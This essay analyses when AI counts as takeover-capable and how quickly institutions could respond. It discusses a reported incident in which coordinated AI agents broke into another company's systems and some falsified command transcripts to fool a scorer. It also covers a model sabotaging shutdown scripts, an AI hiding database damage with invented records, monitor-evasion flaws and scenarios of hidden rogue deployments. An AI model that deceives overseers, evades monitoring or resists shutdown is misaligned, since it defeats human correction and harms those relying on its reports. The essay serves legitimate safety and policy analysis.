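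People at OpenAI had seen parts of this earlier. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and an internal team noticed some of the messages late that month. On 27 June an alert led staff to agents using a message board during a test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, the company removed the agents' access and rebuilt the affected system. The leaders handling that response didn't realise the message board mattered, and testing resumed on 7 July.

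For an intervention-relative definition, these dates are more informative than the break-in itself. OpenAI could stop the agents once it understood what they were doing, because they ran on its computers. Activity against Hugging Face had already dropped sharply by 12 July, partly because many of the test runs had ended, including those of every coordinator the investigators identified. But 69 days passed between the first message, on 12 May, and the day OpenAI made the connection. If a three-month response window had begun with that message, only about three weeks would have remained, which would have been just enough time for the security team in the data centre case.

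The attack also bears on whether separate AI systems would cooperate. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. However, some agents blocked one another's work and ignored requests to stop. All the agents came from one company and most from one model, so the incident provides little evidence about whether AIs from rival companies would join one uprising, which Patel doubts.

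Numbers like these also affect how to read Naam's figures. An AI that rarely succeeds can still be dangerous if it can try many times and recognise when it has succeeded. If 700 agents each had an independent 1% chance of finding a way into a system, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 99.9%, and the successful agent could then tell the others. Low reliability is a much bigger handicap when a single failure would alert the defenders. Most takeover plans probably contain steps of both kinds.

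The investigators found that in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. These cases were small tests and easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, and their chain of thought rarely showed any wish to deceive people. But people rely on the same transcripts to find out what an AI has done, so better forgeries would make it harder to notice a rogue deployment in time.

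### More than halfway to takeover?

Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in August that the July incident felt more than 50% of the way from the cheating publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She was describing a takeover that begins inside an AI company. The earlier cases typically involved one agent that altered a test or looked up an answer. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on projects that outlasted any one of them. Cotra feared that the next warning might be less clear, because later agents could be better at hiding what they had done.

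Some readers took her to mean that a takeover might come within six months. She then explained that she expects AI agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The deployment could then weaken the company's monitoring and recruit newer models as they arrived. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the hidden agents might come to control the company and its future models. If governments and armies depended on those models by then, the agents could seize hard power, meaning control by force.

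One commenter doubted that most of the ways an AI might complete a takeover would be available within six months. Her list included a robot coup, a biological weapon, a nuclear threat, superhuman persuasion and superhuman nanotechnology. Another commenter took her explanation to mean that she expected only the first step toward a takeover in that time. The first commenter then guessed that the hard power would probably be nuclear.

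Her clarified view is compatible with the commenters' doubt. A hidden deployment in February 2027 would have no robot army to command, so its chance of taking over might still be tiny if W includes only what exists on that day. The chance could be much higher if the attempt can include years of waiting, but even then the deployment wouldn't meet Greenblatt's later definition as long as outsiders could still defeat it.

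Cotra's "more than halfway" is harder to assess because the jump she describes is mostly in propensity, which capability-only definitions leave out. She refers to how ambitious, cooperative and deceptive the agents were. Her remark is best read as a judgement that the agents' behaviour is quickly becoming more dangerous, and the comparison with earlier incidents supports that judgement. The remark doesn't measure how much more capability a takeover would require.

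What happened in July may not generalise, because OpenAI ran the agents under weaker safeguards than its public products have and gave many of them tasks they couldn't do. An ordinary customer's agent wouldn't be in that situation. But a company's strongest unreleased models are likely to spend a lot of time in tests, and the rogue deployment that Cotra describes would start inside the company.

### People who think current systems are not the danger

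Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has warned for years about advanced AI, stresses that fears of extinction don't concern current systems. In an AFP interview in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, he said he thinks human misuse, such as a terrorist attack with AI's help, is the higher risk over the next year or two.

Russell sounds more alarmed in Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, where he describes two transitions. After the later one, people "no longer have a say in what happens". The earlier one comes when the time left before that point is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. Russell says most people he talks to think the earlier transition has already happened. Gardels presents the later transition as under way, but Russell's words treat it as still ahead.

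His two statements are consistent. If AI will be able to escape human control in five years and researchers need ten to learn how to control it, the earlier transition has happened even though current AI couldn't harm everyone. The comparison resembles Kokotajlo's point of no return, but passing Russell's earlier transition needn't mean that it is too late, because governments could extend the five years by slowing AI development.

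Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, as low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but adds that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A low rating is evidence that a company doesn't expect disaster from its current model under its current safeguards. The model could still be dangerous if somebody stole it or removed the safeguards, and a model that doesn't seek power can get a low rating however likely it would be to succeed if it tried.

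Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone at more than 10% over the next decade. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" and thinks people can still control and manage the situation. He is right that nobody can calculate Hubinger's figure from past cases, because there aren't any. But his own view that the situation is manageable is also a judgement about probability. His objection applies most to definitions that need a precise threshold, such as 25%, and less to questions that a drill could answer, such as whether OpenAI can find and stop its own agents within three weeks.

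### The verdict depends on the definition

No current AI has a decisive strategic advantage. The July agents couldn't even guarantee that their own runs would continue, and they showed no sign of being able to hold power against governments.

Current models also very probably fall below a 25% bar if the AI must take power for itself in the world as it is. They do mediocre research and are poor at open-ended judgement, and no country has given them control of an army. A government with a bar of 1% should be less confident that they fall below it. METR's measurements cannot distinguish a 0.1% chance of success from a 2% chance, and the July attack showed that agents can gain unauthorised access to another company's systems. The leading company's models may already qualify under Greenblatt's original wording, mostly because that wording assumes a monopoly. METR's finding that AI speeds up research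 strengthens the case that they do.

The evidence suggests that no AI has crossed Greenblatt's later threshold, because institutions can still shut down the agents that people know about. But it can't rule out agents that nobody has found. The investigators looked almost entirely at the period from 7 to 13 July, and a well-hidden deployment would leave records that look normal. If Cotra is right about the pace of progress, this uncertainty is fairly small today but will be considerably larger by the spring of 2027.

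Whether the July incident counted as loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI couldn't reliably direct the agents, which arguably meets the European code's description. Regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly, so the incident doesn't meet the test in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is also far from Cotra's unrecoverable loss of control.

None of these results directly brings self-sufficiency much closer, since neither METR's software tasks nor the July attack involved keeping a power station or chip factory running. Faster AI research could bring it closer indirectly, but how much closer depends on whether Cotra or Lee is right about robots.

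The research figures may matter most for the theft test. Suppose AI accounts for just over half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, so that AI alone raises the pace to about 1.5. A thief who got the same benefit from a stolen model would make an extra six months of progress in a year. That would be valuable to a rival state with plenty of chips and researchers, but nearly useless to a criminal group without them. Whether it would double the risk of takeover cannot be determined from METR's assessment or the July incident, because that depends on who the thief is and how good their own models already are.

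## What people could do within a few months

Nobody can apply Greenblatt's later definition without estimating how good the best human response would be. A response has four steps. Somebody has to notice the problem, the people with authority have to agree to act, they have to carry out the action, and its effect has to last until the threat is gone. The first three steps have to fit into the time available:

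time to notice + time to agree + time to act ≤ time until the AI is out of reach

In the data centre case, the model starts its hidden copies on 1 April and they reach hardware abroad on 1 August, which gives people about 17 weeks. If people need ten weeks to notice the copies, four to agree on what to do and three to wipe them, they would only just succeed. Halving the time the security team takes to wipe the copies would save a week and a half, while halving the time it takes to notice them would save five weeks.

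### Noticing

OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. One case involved access on 18 June to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the access in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 to tell the government, depending on the date in August. If a three-month response window had opened on 18 June, the government would have had about a week left when it was told, but the team in the data centre case needs three weeks.

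OpenAI noticed a later incident much faster. On 20 September, a research model trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog exploited a gap in the network filtering to consult an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began a review three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). But the software might have missed an agent that was trying to hide. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors.

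It is harder to notice that a series of incidents adds up to a serious danger. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that American intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. Analysts first list indicators, meaning behaviours that would be a warning if they occurred, and then look for documented cases. The authors, who work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, propose seven indicators:

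- scheming
- manipulation
- deception
- self-preservation
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of a goal that only looked right in training
- gradual drift away from safe behaviour

They combine these into a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1, researchers have seen the behaviours only in laboratories and controlled tests. Level 3 includes cases where two or more indicators appear in the same system. Level 4 includes cases where three or more appear, or where a system actively undermines safety mechanisms. At Level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures don't work. The scale also marks the point beyond which people can restore safety only by destructive means.

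The July attack shows how hard the scale would be to use in a crisis. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But the agents broke into another company, and some falsified the record of their commands, which suggests Level 3 or 4. A government whose emergency plan started at Level 4 would have had to decide which level applied before acting. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. They warn that by Level 4 the dangerous systems may already be in use at scale, and that at the highest levels AI may act too fast for people to contain it. A government that wants months to respond would therefore have to act at a lower level, on weaker evidence.

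### Agreeing

A single company can pause training quickly because it needs only its own agreement. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the day of the chatbot incident. The public learned of the pause on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer.

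The halt after the Hugging Face attack is harder to date. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places it in July. On 18 August, 29 days after it had linked its agents to the attack, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

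Those decisions were about as easy as such decisions get, because each company controlled the machines involved, lost only a few weeks and didn't need a competitor's consent. They are good evidence that a developer will stop briefly after an embarrassing incident, but weak evidence about whether it would stop for a year while its rivals kept going.

Governments have been slower to agree. Condon reports that in September President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information about AI dangers. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China.

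People may also disagree about what has happened. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this, and the department said it had found no evidence of any impact on the site. All of this could be true, since a failed attempt may leave no trace. But an official who wanted a reason to wait could have cited the attempt's failure, the lack of confirmation from OpenAI, or the lack of evidence of any impact.

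*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise on a much worse case, in which players acted as the US president's most senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack. According to the full RAND report, the players learned about one week into the game that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computers, with no known motive. In a real attack, finding this out may take longer. OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to work out that its agents were involved, even though they were running on its own computers. No single company would have had the logs if the agents had been running on strangers' machines.

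Even then, the advisers would have to understand what they were told. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises of its own, which supported its suspicion that policymakers know far less than AI researchers about what loss of control could involve. This is one reason institutions would do less than they could.

Gruetzemacher proposes making some of these decisions in advance. He distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as when AI systems interact too quickly for people to intervene, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents he recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast. For adversarial cases he recommends a series of increasingly severe measures. More senior officials would authorise each successive measure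 and keep it in force until they had verified that it was safe to lift.

Circuit breakers act without waiting for agreement, but they also go off by mistake. Idling a data centre for an hour by mistake is tolerable, but causing a national blackout would be disastrous, so Gruetzemacher generally wouldn't use them for the most drastic measures. His scheme also needs someone to tell the two kinds of incident apart while one is happening, and he acknowledges that he hasn't explained how. The July agents, for example, behaved like adversaries without trying to escape human control.

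### Acting

In September, OpenAI noticed the problem and had a person looking at it within about 18 minutes, but the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. Exame reports that an automatic stop didn't work as expected and that the failure confused staff.

The delay did little harm, because the model had only asked a chatbot for help and never identified the person in the blog. It could have mattered a great deal if the model had been copying its own weights. Copying two terabytes of weights over a connection that carries ten gigabits a second would take about 27 minutes.

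People can't count on the AI to help them stop it. The coding AI that wiped a company's production database in 2025 also invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the damage. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add that it wrongly told its users they couldn't restore the data, which delayed the recovery. They also describe Palisade Research's tests of whether models would let themselves be switched off mid-task. OpenAI's o3, now an old model, sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials. Clearer instructions reduced the sabotage in some models but didn't end it. The model had access to the script, so the result mostly supports putting the switch somewhere the model can't access.

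The further the AI has spread, the more drastic the action must be. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes. Class 0 covers anything up to disrupting one data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down groups of data centres, cutting networks and disabling robots. Class 2 means an emergency shutdown of power and factories over a wide area, which would harm perhaps billions of people who depend on them for food, water and medical care. He describes a short period, just after a capable AI breaks free, when it still depends on computers that people can identify and less drastic measures can still work.

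Gruetzemacher's rule for moving up a class could make people act too late. He writes that officials would ideally start Class 1 or Class 2 measures once the damage to society exceeded roughly the damage the measures would do. But the hidden copies in the data centre do almost no damage before August. Suppose they have cost the company $1 million so far and have a 5% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage later. The expected loss of $500 billion would justify a $50 billion shutdown, but the damage so far would not. Elsewhere he weighs the threat as well as the damage, which is the better rule, although officials would have to defend a huge expense with a probability.

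### When the copies are everywhere

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three ways the United States could act alone and at short notice against an AI that had already spread around the world.

The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics and damage power grids. A single pulse is strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with gaps between them to let the atmosphere recover. Nobody knows how well this would work. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and many devices have some built-in protection. The blackout might hurt people more than the AI. To other nuclear powers, the operation would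 look exactly like the start of a nuclear attack. Pulses might be practical against a short list of data centres, but cutting off their power would be easier.

The second option is to shut down the internet, and Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

- **Withdrawing the routes.** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest backbone providers withdrew that information at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of those providers are probably outside the United States.
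- **Disabling the address book.** Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers behind the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Without the servers, most lookups would fail after about a day, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Cutting the connections.** Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points as well as satellites and private networks, so some traffic would get through.

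All three would hinder the AI without removing it. People would then have to hunt it down without the internet, which they also use to run hospitals, banks and armies.

The third option is to release other AI. Digital vermin, as Vermeer calls them, would copy themselves onto the same machines as the rogue AI and use up its computing power. A hunter/killer AI would find the rogue AI and delete it. This is the only one of the three options designed to eradicate the rogue AI without wrecking the hardware, and Vermeer thinks it is relatively more likely to work. Neither tool exists yet. A hunter/killer AI under tight human control might lose to a rogue AI without such limits, but it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find computing power wherever it could.

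Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, so prevention is paramount. This is good evidence that people have few options once an AI has spread worldwide, but it doesn't show that they have few options before then, because he deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. He also assumes an AI that can run without human maintenance. Today's systems can't repair a power line, so a blackout would hold them back for longer. He thinks countries would have more options if they had planned together beforehand, which would put Greenblatt's threshold later.

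### Making it last

During its September pause, OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, using code and hints from its researchers. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked the access on 20 September. In a statement quoted by ANI, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

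The 11-day pause probably left OpenAI better able to prevent escapes of this kind, not just postpone them. But that is largely OpenAI's own assessment, and the company admits that future models may find other gaps. METR and Redwood hadn't verified its repairs to the flaws they found. The pause also did nothing about other companies' models, and it couldn't have stopped a copy that had already escaped.

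A software fix is effective only if it reaches everyone who needs it. During the exercise, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. According to The Straits Times, someone had fixed the cause in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but no new version came out at the time, so users' copies stayed vulnerable for months.

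An adversary would make the last step even harder. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among people's phones and home computers and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that the emergency restrictions are ending, it restarts the AI with information about why its first attempt failed. Keeping the restrictions indefinitely would prevent this, and replacing the world's networks and computers would be nearly as safe. He doubts anyone would do either unless the damage was already close to existential.

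Countries might prefer to stop a dangerous project before it finishes. A strategy proposed in 2025 would have states deter one another by threatening to disable any rival project that seemed about to produce dominant AI, with cyberattacks first and strikes on data centres if those failed. Ideally nobody would have to carry out the threat, because a state that expected sabotage would gain little by racing.

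Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project works as a deterrent only if a state can see how close the rival is, and satellite photographs don't show a breakthrough in software. If AI does most of the research, the last stage might take only weeks. Sabotage destroys machines but leaves the researchers' knowledge and any hidden copies of the weights, so a rival could rebuild underground. A state that feared losing its ability to strike later would also have a reason to strike now. The strategy could still gain useful time if the threat remained credible year after year. But it deters governments, and an AI that had escaped its own government's control might not be deterred by a threat to that government's data centres.

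The table gives a rough judgement of each response in two situations that make a takeover harder to stop.

| Response | What it does | Copies run outside known data centres | The government depends on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company wipes the copies | Stops the takeover if it finds them all | Fails | Works on hidden copies, but not on the systems in official use |
| The company pauses training | Delays stronger models | Leaves the copies running | Helps little |
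| Officials cut power to data centres | Contains the AI | Misses the copies | Shuts down public services too |
| States shut down the internet | Slows the AI's spread | Still slows it | Cripples the response as well |
| People release a hunter/killer AI | Might remove the AI | Might still work | May also delete systems the state needs |
| A rival state sabotages the project | Delays it | Fails unless the saboteur finds them | Makes retaliation more likely |

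Much of the harm from dependence on AI comes at the second step, when people have to agree. If a week without AI would kill 100 people in a country, a minister might order a shutdown on fairly weak evidence. If hospitals and food deliveries relied on AI so heavily that the week would kill 100,000, the minister would want to be almost certain first. The investigation could then use up the whole response window, even though the off switch still worked.

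### How much better the response could be

That also means a country can improve its response without building a better shutdown switch. Gruetzemacher recommends secure supplies of food, medicine and power, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown that people can survive. In the example, stockpiles and backup systems that cut the deaths from 100,000 to 1,000 would let the minister act on much weaker evidence, and therefore much sooner.

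He also wants defences that don't require anyone to outwit a superintelligence. Robots could have hardware that stops them working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment that humans control. Restarting a power station after an emergency shutdown could require two people on site. An AI facing such defences would have to rely on less certain methods, such as persuading the staff, and each attempt would risk alerting someone.

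This kind of work is usually called *hardening*. The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper whose authors are optimistic that the United States can protect its infrastructure even from a superintelligence. The essay points out that success would help against any attacker, including a misaligned AI, a rogue state or a company trying to seize power, whereas aligning one company's model doesn't protect against anyone else's. Successful hardening would also make freely downloadable models much less dangerous.

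Such measures may also be easier to agree on than a slowdown, because a country can take them whatever it believes about the race. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States focus on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience as a core part of a competitive national strategy, an argument that might appeal even to a president who refuses to slow down.

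AI can help defenders find and fix security flaws. The agents that attacked OpenAI's research environments found unknown flaws quickly enough for the company to repair them within an 11-day pause. Researchers helped the agents, but defenders can usually give their own AI that kind of help, while an attacker has to do without it or steal the code first. If defenders everywhere could find and fix flaws this quickly, an AI would have fewer ways to escape and people would have more time to notice it trying. Defenders would still need to know they could trust the AI doing the searching, since a misaligned one could leave flaws unreported and use them itself.

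Hardening would help least against a coup by the people in charge. A head of government who wants to use AI to seize lasting power may already control the robots' authorisation codes and appoint the staff who guard the power stations. To stop that, other people would need the power to refuse orders, which means dividing the codes and the command among institutions that the head of government can't dismiss.

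## When policy has to act under each definition

If an AI that could take over will exist by March 2029, safeguards against it have to work by then, so people have to start on them earlier. How much earlier depends on the lead time, which is the time between deciding to act and the action taking effect, and on how old the test results are when the people in charge see them.

Let L be the lead time plus the age of the results, in months. If the ability that the tests measure doubles every d months, the people in charge should act once they see a result of

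trigger = threshold × 2^(−L/d)

If an ability doubles every d months, it doubles L/d times in the L months before it reaches the threshold. Suppose a safeguard takes nine months of work and test results arrive three months late, so L is 12. If the ability doubles every four months, as METR's time horizons have recently done, it doubles three times in those 12 months, and the trigger is one eighth of the threshold. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger is about 30% of the threshold.

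| Lead time plus age of results | Trigger if ability doubles every 4 months | Trigger if ability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 35% of the threshold | 55% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 9% |

A government that assumes seven months when the correct figure is four will wait for a result of 30%. When it sees that result, the AI will be about four months from the threshold, and the safeguard will be five months late. If the government makes the opposite mistake, the safeguard will be ready nine months early, which also has drawbacks, but people can recover from them.

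The doubling time can also shrink, especially if AI speeds up AI research. If the next three doublings take four, three and two months, the government has nine months instead of the year it was counting on.

### What the trigger should measure

The formula needs a quantity that grows steadily and reaches a known level when takeover becomes possible, but no such quantity exists. Time horizons leave out persuasion and much else that a takeover would need, and nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough. The computing power used for training is easier to measure, but a given amount doesn't always imply the same risk. *Comments on Manheim’s “What’s in a Pause?”* points out that better algorithms could make a compute limit plausibly unsafe tomorrow even if it is very probably safe today.

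The chance that a takeover attempt would succeed is closer to what people care about, but it doesn't double at regular intervals. In the earlier series of five models, finished six months apart, the chances were 2%, 8%, 20%, 45% and 80%. If the bar is 25%, a government that needs a year has to act on the second model, at 8%, which is about a third of the bar. If the bar is 10%, it has to act on the first model, at 2%, which is a fifth of the bar.

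A government could instead track several abilities, such as hacking, research and manipulation, and act when any one of them reaches a preset level. It would be less likely to miss a warning but would have more false alarms.

Some dangers arise suddenly. If a defence ministry put an AI in command of a robot army, the AI's chance of taking over might jump from 1% to 40% in a day. Earlier tests of the model would not show a partial increase that could serve as a warning. The only workable trigger for policy is the decision to deploy the AI, so the ministry has to review the contract before signing it.

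### Two deadlines in one data centre

In the data centre case, the AI is takeover-capable from January under a capability-only definition that leaves out the security team. Under Greenblatt's later definition, it is takeover-capable from 11 July, when it is too late to call the team.

A law that lets the government send in the team without the company's consent could take a year to pass and put into practice. In that case, lawmakers must start by the previous January to have it ready by January, or by the previous July to have it ready by 10 July. If they wait until the AI meets either definition, the law will be ready months after the copies have left.

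The capability-only date lets evaluators run the same test on every model without first judging a ministry's competence. In this example it also leaves six months to spare, which could be very useful if the company is slow to notice the copies. But as long as evaluators keep their assumptions about the world fixed, the date is the same for a country with an excellent emergency team as for a country with none, so neither can use it to work out how much time better preparation would gain.

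Greenblatt's date does take the team into account. It allows for the months that an emergency response takes, but not for the years it can take to pass the laws, train the people and install the equipment that the response depends on. If AI will be takeover-capable in 2030 under this definition, even a response that began immediately in 2030 and took a few months would no longer be enough. A minister who hears that date has to subtract the years of preparation from it, and could easily misread it as meaning that there is time until 2030 to regulate AI.

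The date when AI reaches the threshold also moves as institutions get stronger or weaker. Suppose today's AI scores 100 on some measure of ability, its score doubles every four months, and institutions can stop any AI that scores below 800. If institutions stay as they are, AI reaches the threshold after three doublings, or 12 months. If better security and new emergency powers double the score institutions can handle every year, AI gains a quarter of a doubling each month and institutions gain a twelfth. The gap then closes by a sixth of a doubling a month, and AI reaches the threshold in 18 months. If growing dependence on AI instead halves the score institutions can handle every year, AI reaches the threshold in nine months, and a law that takes a year will be three months late.

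A single reform that doubles what institutions can handle gains four months if AI ability doubles every four months, but seven months if it doubles every seven. Slowing AI development therefore increases the time gained from every improvement in institutions. Occasional reforms aren't enough to keep pace while AI ability keeps doubling, because institutions would have to improve as fast as the AI does.

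The substitutes for these definitions lead to different deadlines. Self-sufficiency could come years after a takeover, so it can't serve as a deadline for preventing one. The theft test sets a deadline at the end of each training run. A company that needs a year to improve its security and finishes a model every six months has to apply the test to a forecast of the model after next.

### What secrecy costs

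Greenblatt's later threshold is meant to mark when alerting the world becomes much less useful and human institutions can no longer easily get a seat at the table. The part about alerting the world rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Before the threshold, people could still prevent a takeover by acting on institutions they control.
2. People are more likely to do so if they understand the situation.
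3. After the threshold, acting on those institutions is no longer enough.

It follows that informing people reduces the risk much more before the threshold than after it. The first and third premises are true by definition, so the argument's strength depends on the second.

In the earlier example, the best response cuts the risk of takeover from 40% to 5%, so publicity that raised the chance of that response from 30% to 50% would lower the overall risk by seven percentage points. After the threshold, the best response might cut the risk only from 40% to 35%, and the same publicity would lower the overall risk by one point. That reduction is still worth having, and it is consistent with Greenblatt's wording.

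But people who understand the situation might respond badly. A rival government might speed up its own project if it learns how strong a company's AI is, so publicity could raise both the 40% and the chance of a response.

Gaining a share in an AI project's decisions is a separate matter because it depends on bargaining power. Before the threshold, a government that could shut the project down can demand that share. Once a small group could use its AI to resist any intervention, the group no longer has to agree to the demand.

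If the argument is right, information has to reach outsiders early, but companies usually haven't released the strongest models. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. Even the low end of that range would use up a three-month response window, and he expected company leaders to keep the secret for longer once their AI could match the best humans at every mental task.

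Secrecy also delays the test results that outsiders see. If an ability doubles every four months, public results that are three to nine months old understate it by a factor of between 1.7 and 4.8. A company that sees its own results promptly can act when they reach one eighth of the threshold. Outsiders who see those results six months later but need the same lead time would have to act when the results they see are at about 4% of the threshold, which is much weaker evidence.

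Kokotajlo expects leaders to fear that the public will turn against them, competitors will race harder, and the government might shut them down. The Manhattan Project's leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing funding, yet Soviet spies found out about it. Kokotajlo predicts that a few dozen people would check whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and people from the executive branch would decide which worries to take seriously. That group might have to choose, for example, between keeping a powerful system and retraining it at great expense into a weaker one whose thoughts people could monitor.

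He used to think that openness would set off a dangerous race. He now thinks that the race is happening anyway and that rivals will run about as fast as they can regardless. His proposals would keep the weights secret but reveal much of the rest:

- Once a model reaches a certain score, the company publishes the best results of all its internal models.
- At least ten thousand outside researchers get monitored access to every model that the company uses internally.
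- The company publishes its argument that the models are safe, keeps it up to date, and lets employees criticise it in public without approval.

He admits that hostile groups would learn some things sooner, but thinks people exaggerate this drawback because the main foreign adversaries would know anyway. That is plausible for a state with good spies but less so for criminals. Giving ten thousand people access would also require strong monitoring, since some might try to misuse the models.

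One critic replied that publicity wouldn't spread power more widely, because whoever chooses the goals of an obedient superintelligence has all the power, and if the developers tell the president, the president will take it from them. The critic also said that nobody has a reliable way to combine the wishes of all humanity, so even an honest attempt at a democratic choice might go badly. This is a serious objection to relying on transparency to prevent a coup, but a much weaker one to relying on it to catch misalignment, because outside researchers could find a flaw in the AI no matter who ends up in charge. The objection also assumes that the superintelligence already exists or nearly does, whereas Greenblatt's argument concerns the period when legislatures and courts could still step in.

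### The case for waiting

Acting early means acting on weak evidence. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, it is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

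The dilemma describes drawbacks to acting early and to acting late, so it doesn't by itself favour waiting. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. For AI, that favours a requirement to report test results over a permanent ban, and a ban that expires after a year over one that doesn't. It also counts against letting public services depend on AI so heavily that nobody can switch it off.

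The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a stronger case against drastic early action in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adapt slowly. They want governments to focus on resilience, which means limiting harm and recovering from it whatever its source. They oppose attempts to keep AI in a few hands, partly because this would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

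Resilience is a good choice for policymakers who disagree about the risks, because secure networks and backup systems are useful in almost any future. But resilience alone can't address takeover, because takeover is by definition an irreversible loss of control. The slow spread of AI is also less reassuring about AI companies than about hospitals or farms, because AI companies adopt their own systems faster than anyone else, and a rogue deployment would probably begin in one of them.

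*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* gives another reason for patience. If AI improves continuously, people have more than one chance to get it right, because they will probably see many uses of AI, and many accidents, long before any system can kill everyone. This is a good argument against expecting a harmless assistant to become that dangerous overnight, but continuous progress can still be fast. An ability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year without any sudden jump, and a legislature might take that long just to debate the first accident.

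False alarms do more than inconvenience people. The research group EleutherAI notes that AI's benefits could be very large, so controlling it can be very expensive and will meet fierce opposition. It adds that creating the option to halt all AI development would give a regulator a huge amount of power. A government that halts AI on weak evidence and turns out to be wrong may also find it harder to persuade anyone next time.

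### Building the switch before deciding to use it

One reply to the case for waiting separates the ability to stop AI development from the decision to stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the term "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world halt frontier AI on demand. Governments would need to know where the specialised chips are, check what people use them for, and be able to enforce a ban. The halt itself, a separate step, would be a worldwide moratorium lasting until researchers had good reason to believe they could continue safely, which might take decades.

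MIRI's team wants the halt to happen eventually, but argues in the agenda that even people who doubt AI will be misaligned should want the switch, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other national security threats.

Under the timing formula, having a switch already in place would allow a much later decision to halt. Suppose a switch takes 24 months to build and two to use, test results are four months old, and ability doubles every four months. Without a switch, L is 30 months, and the world has to start building one when test results reach about 0.6% of the threshold. With a switch in place, L is six months, and the decision to halt can wait until results reach 35% of the threshold. People who want better evidence before a halt therefore have a reason to support building the switch now.

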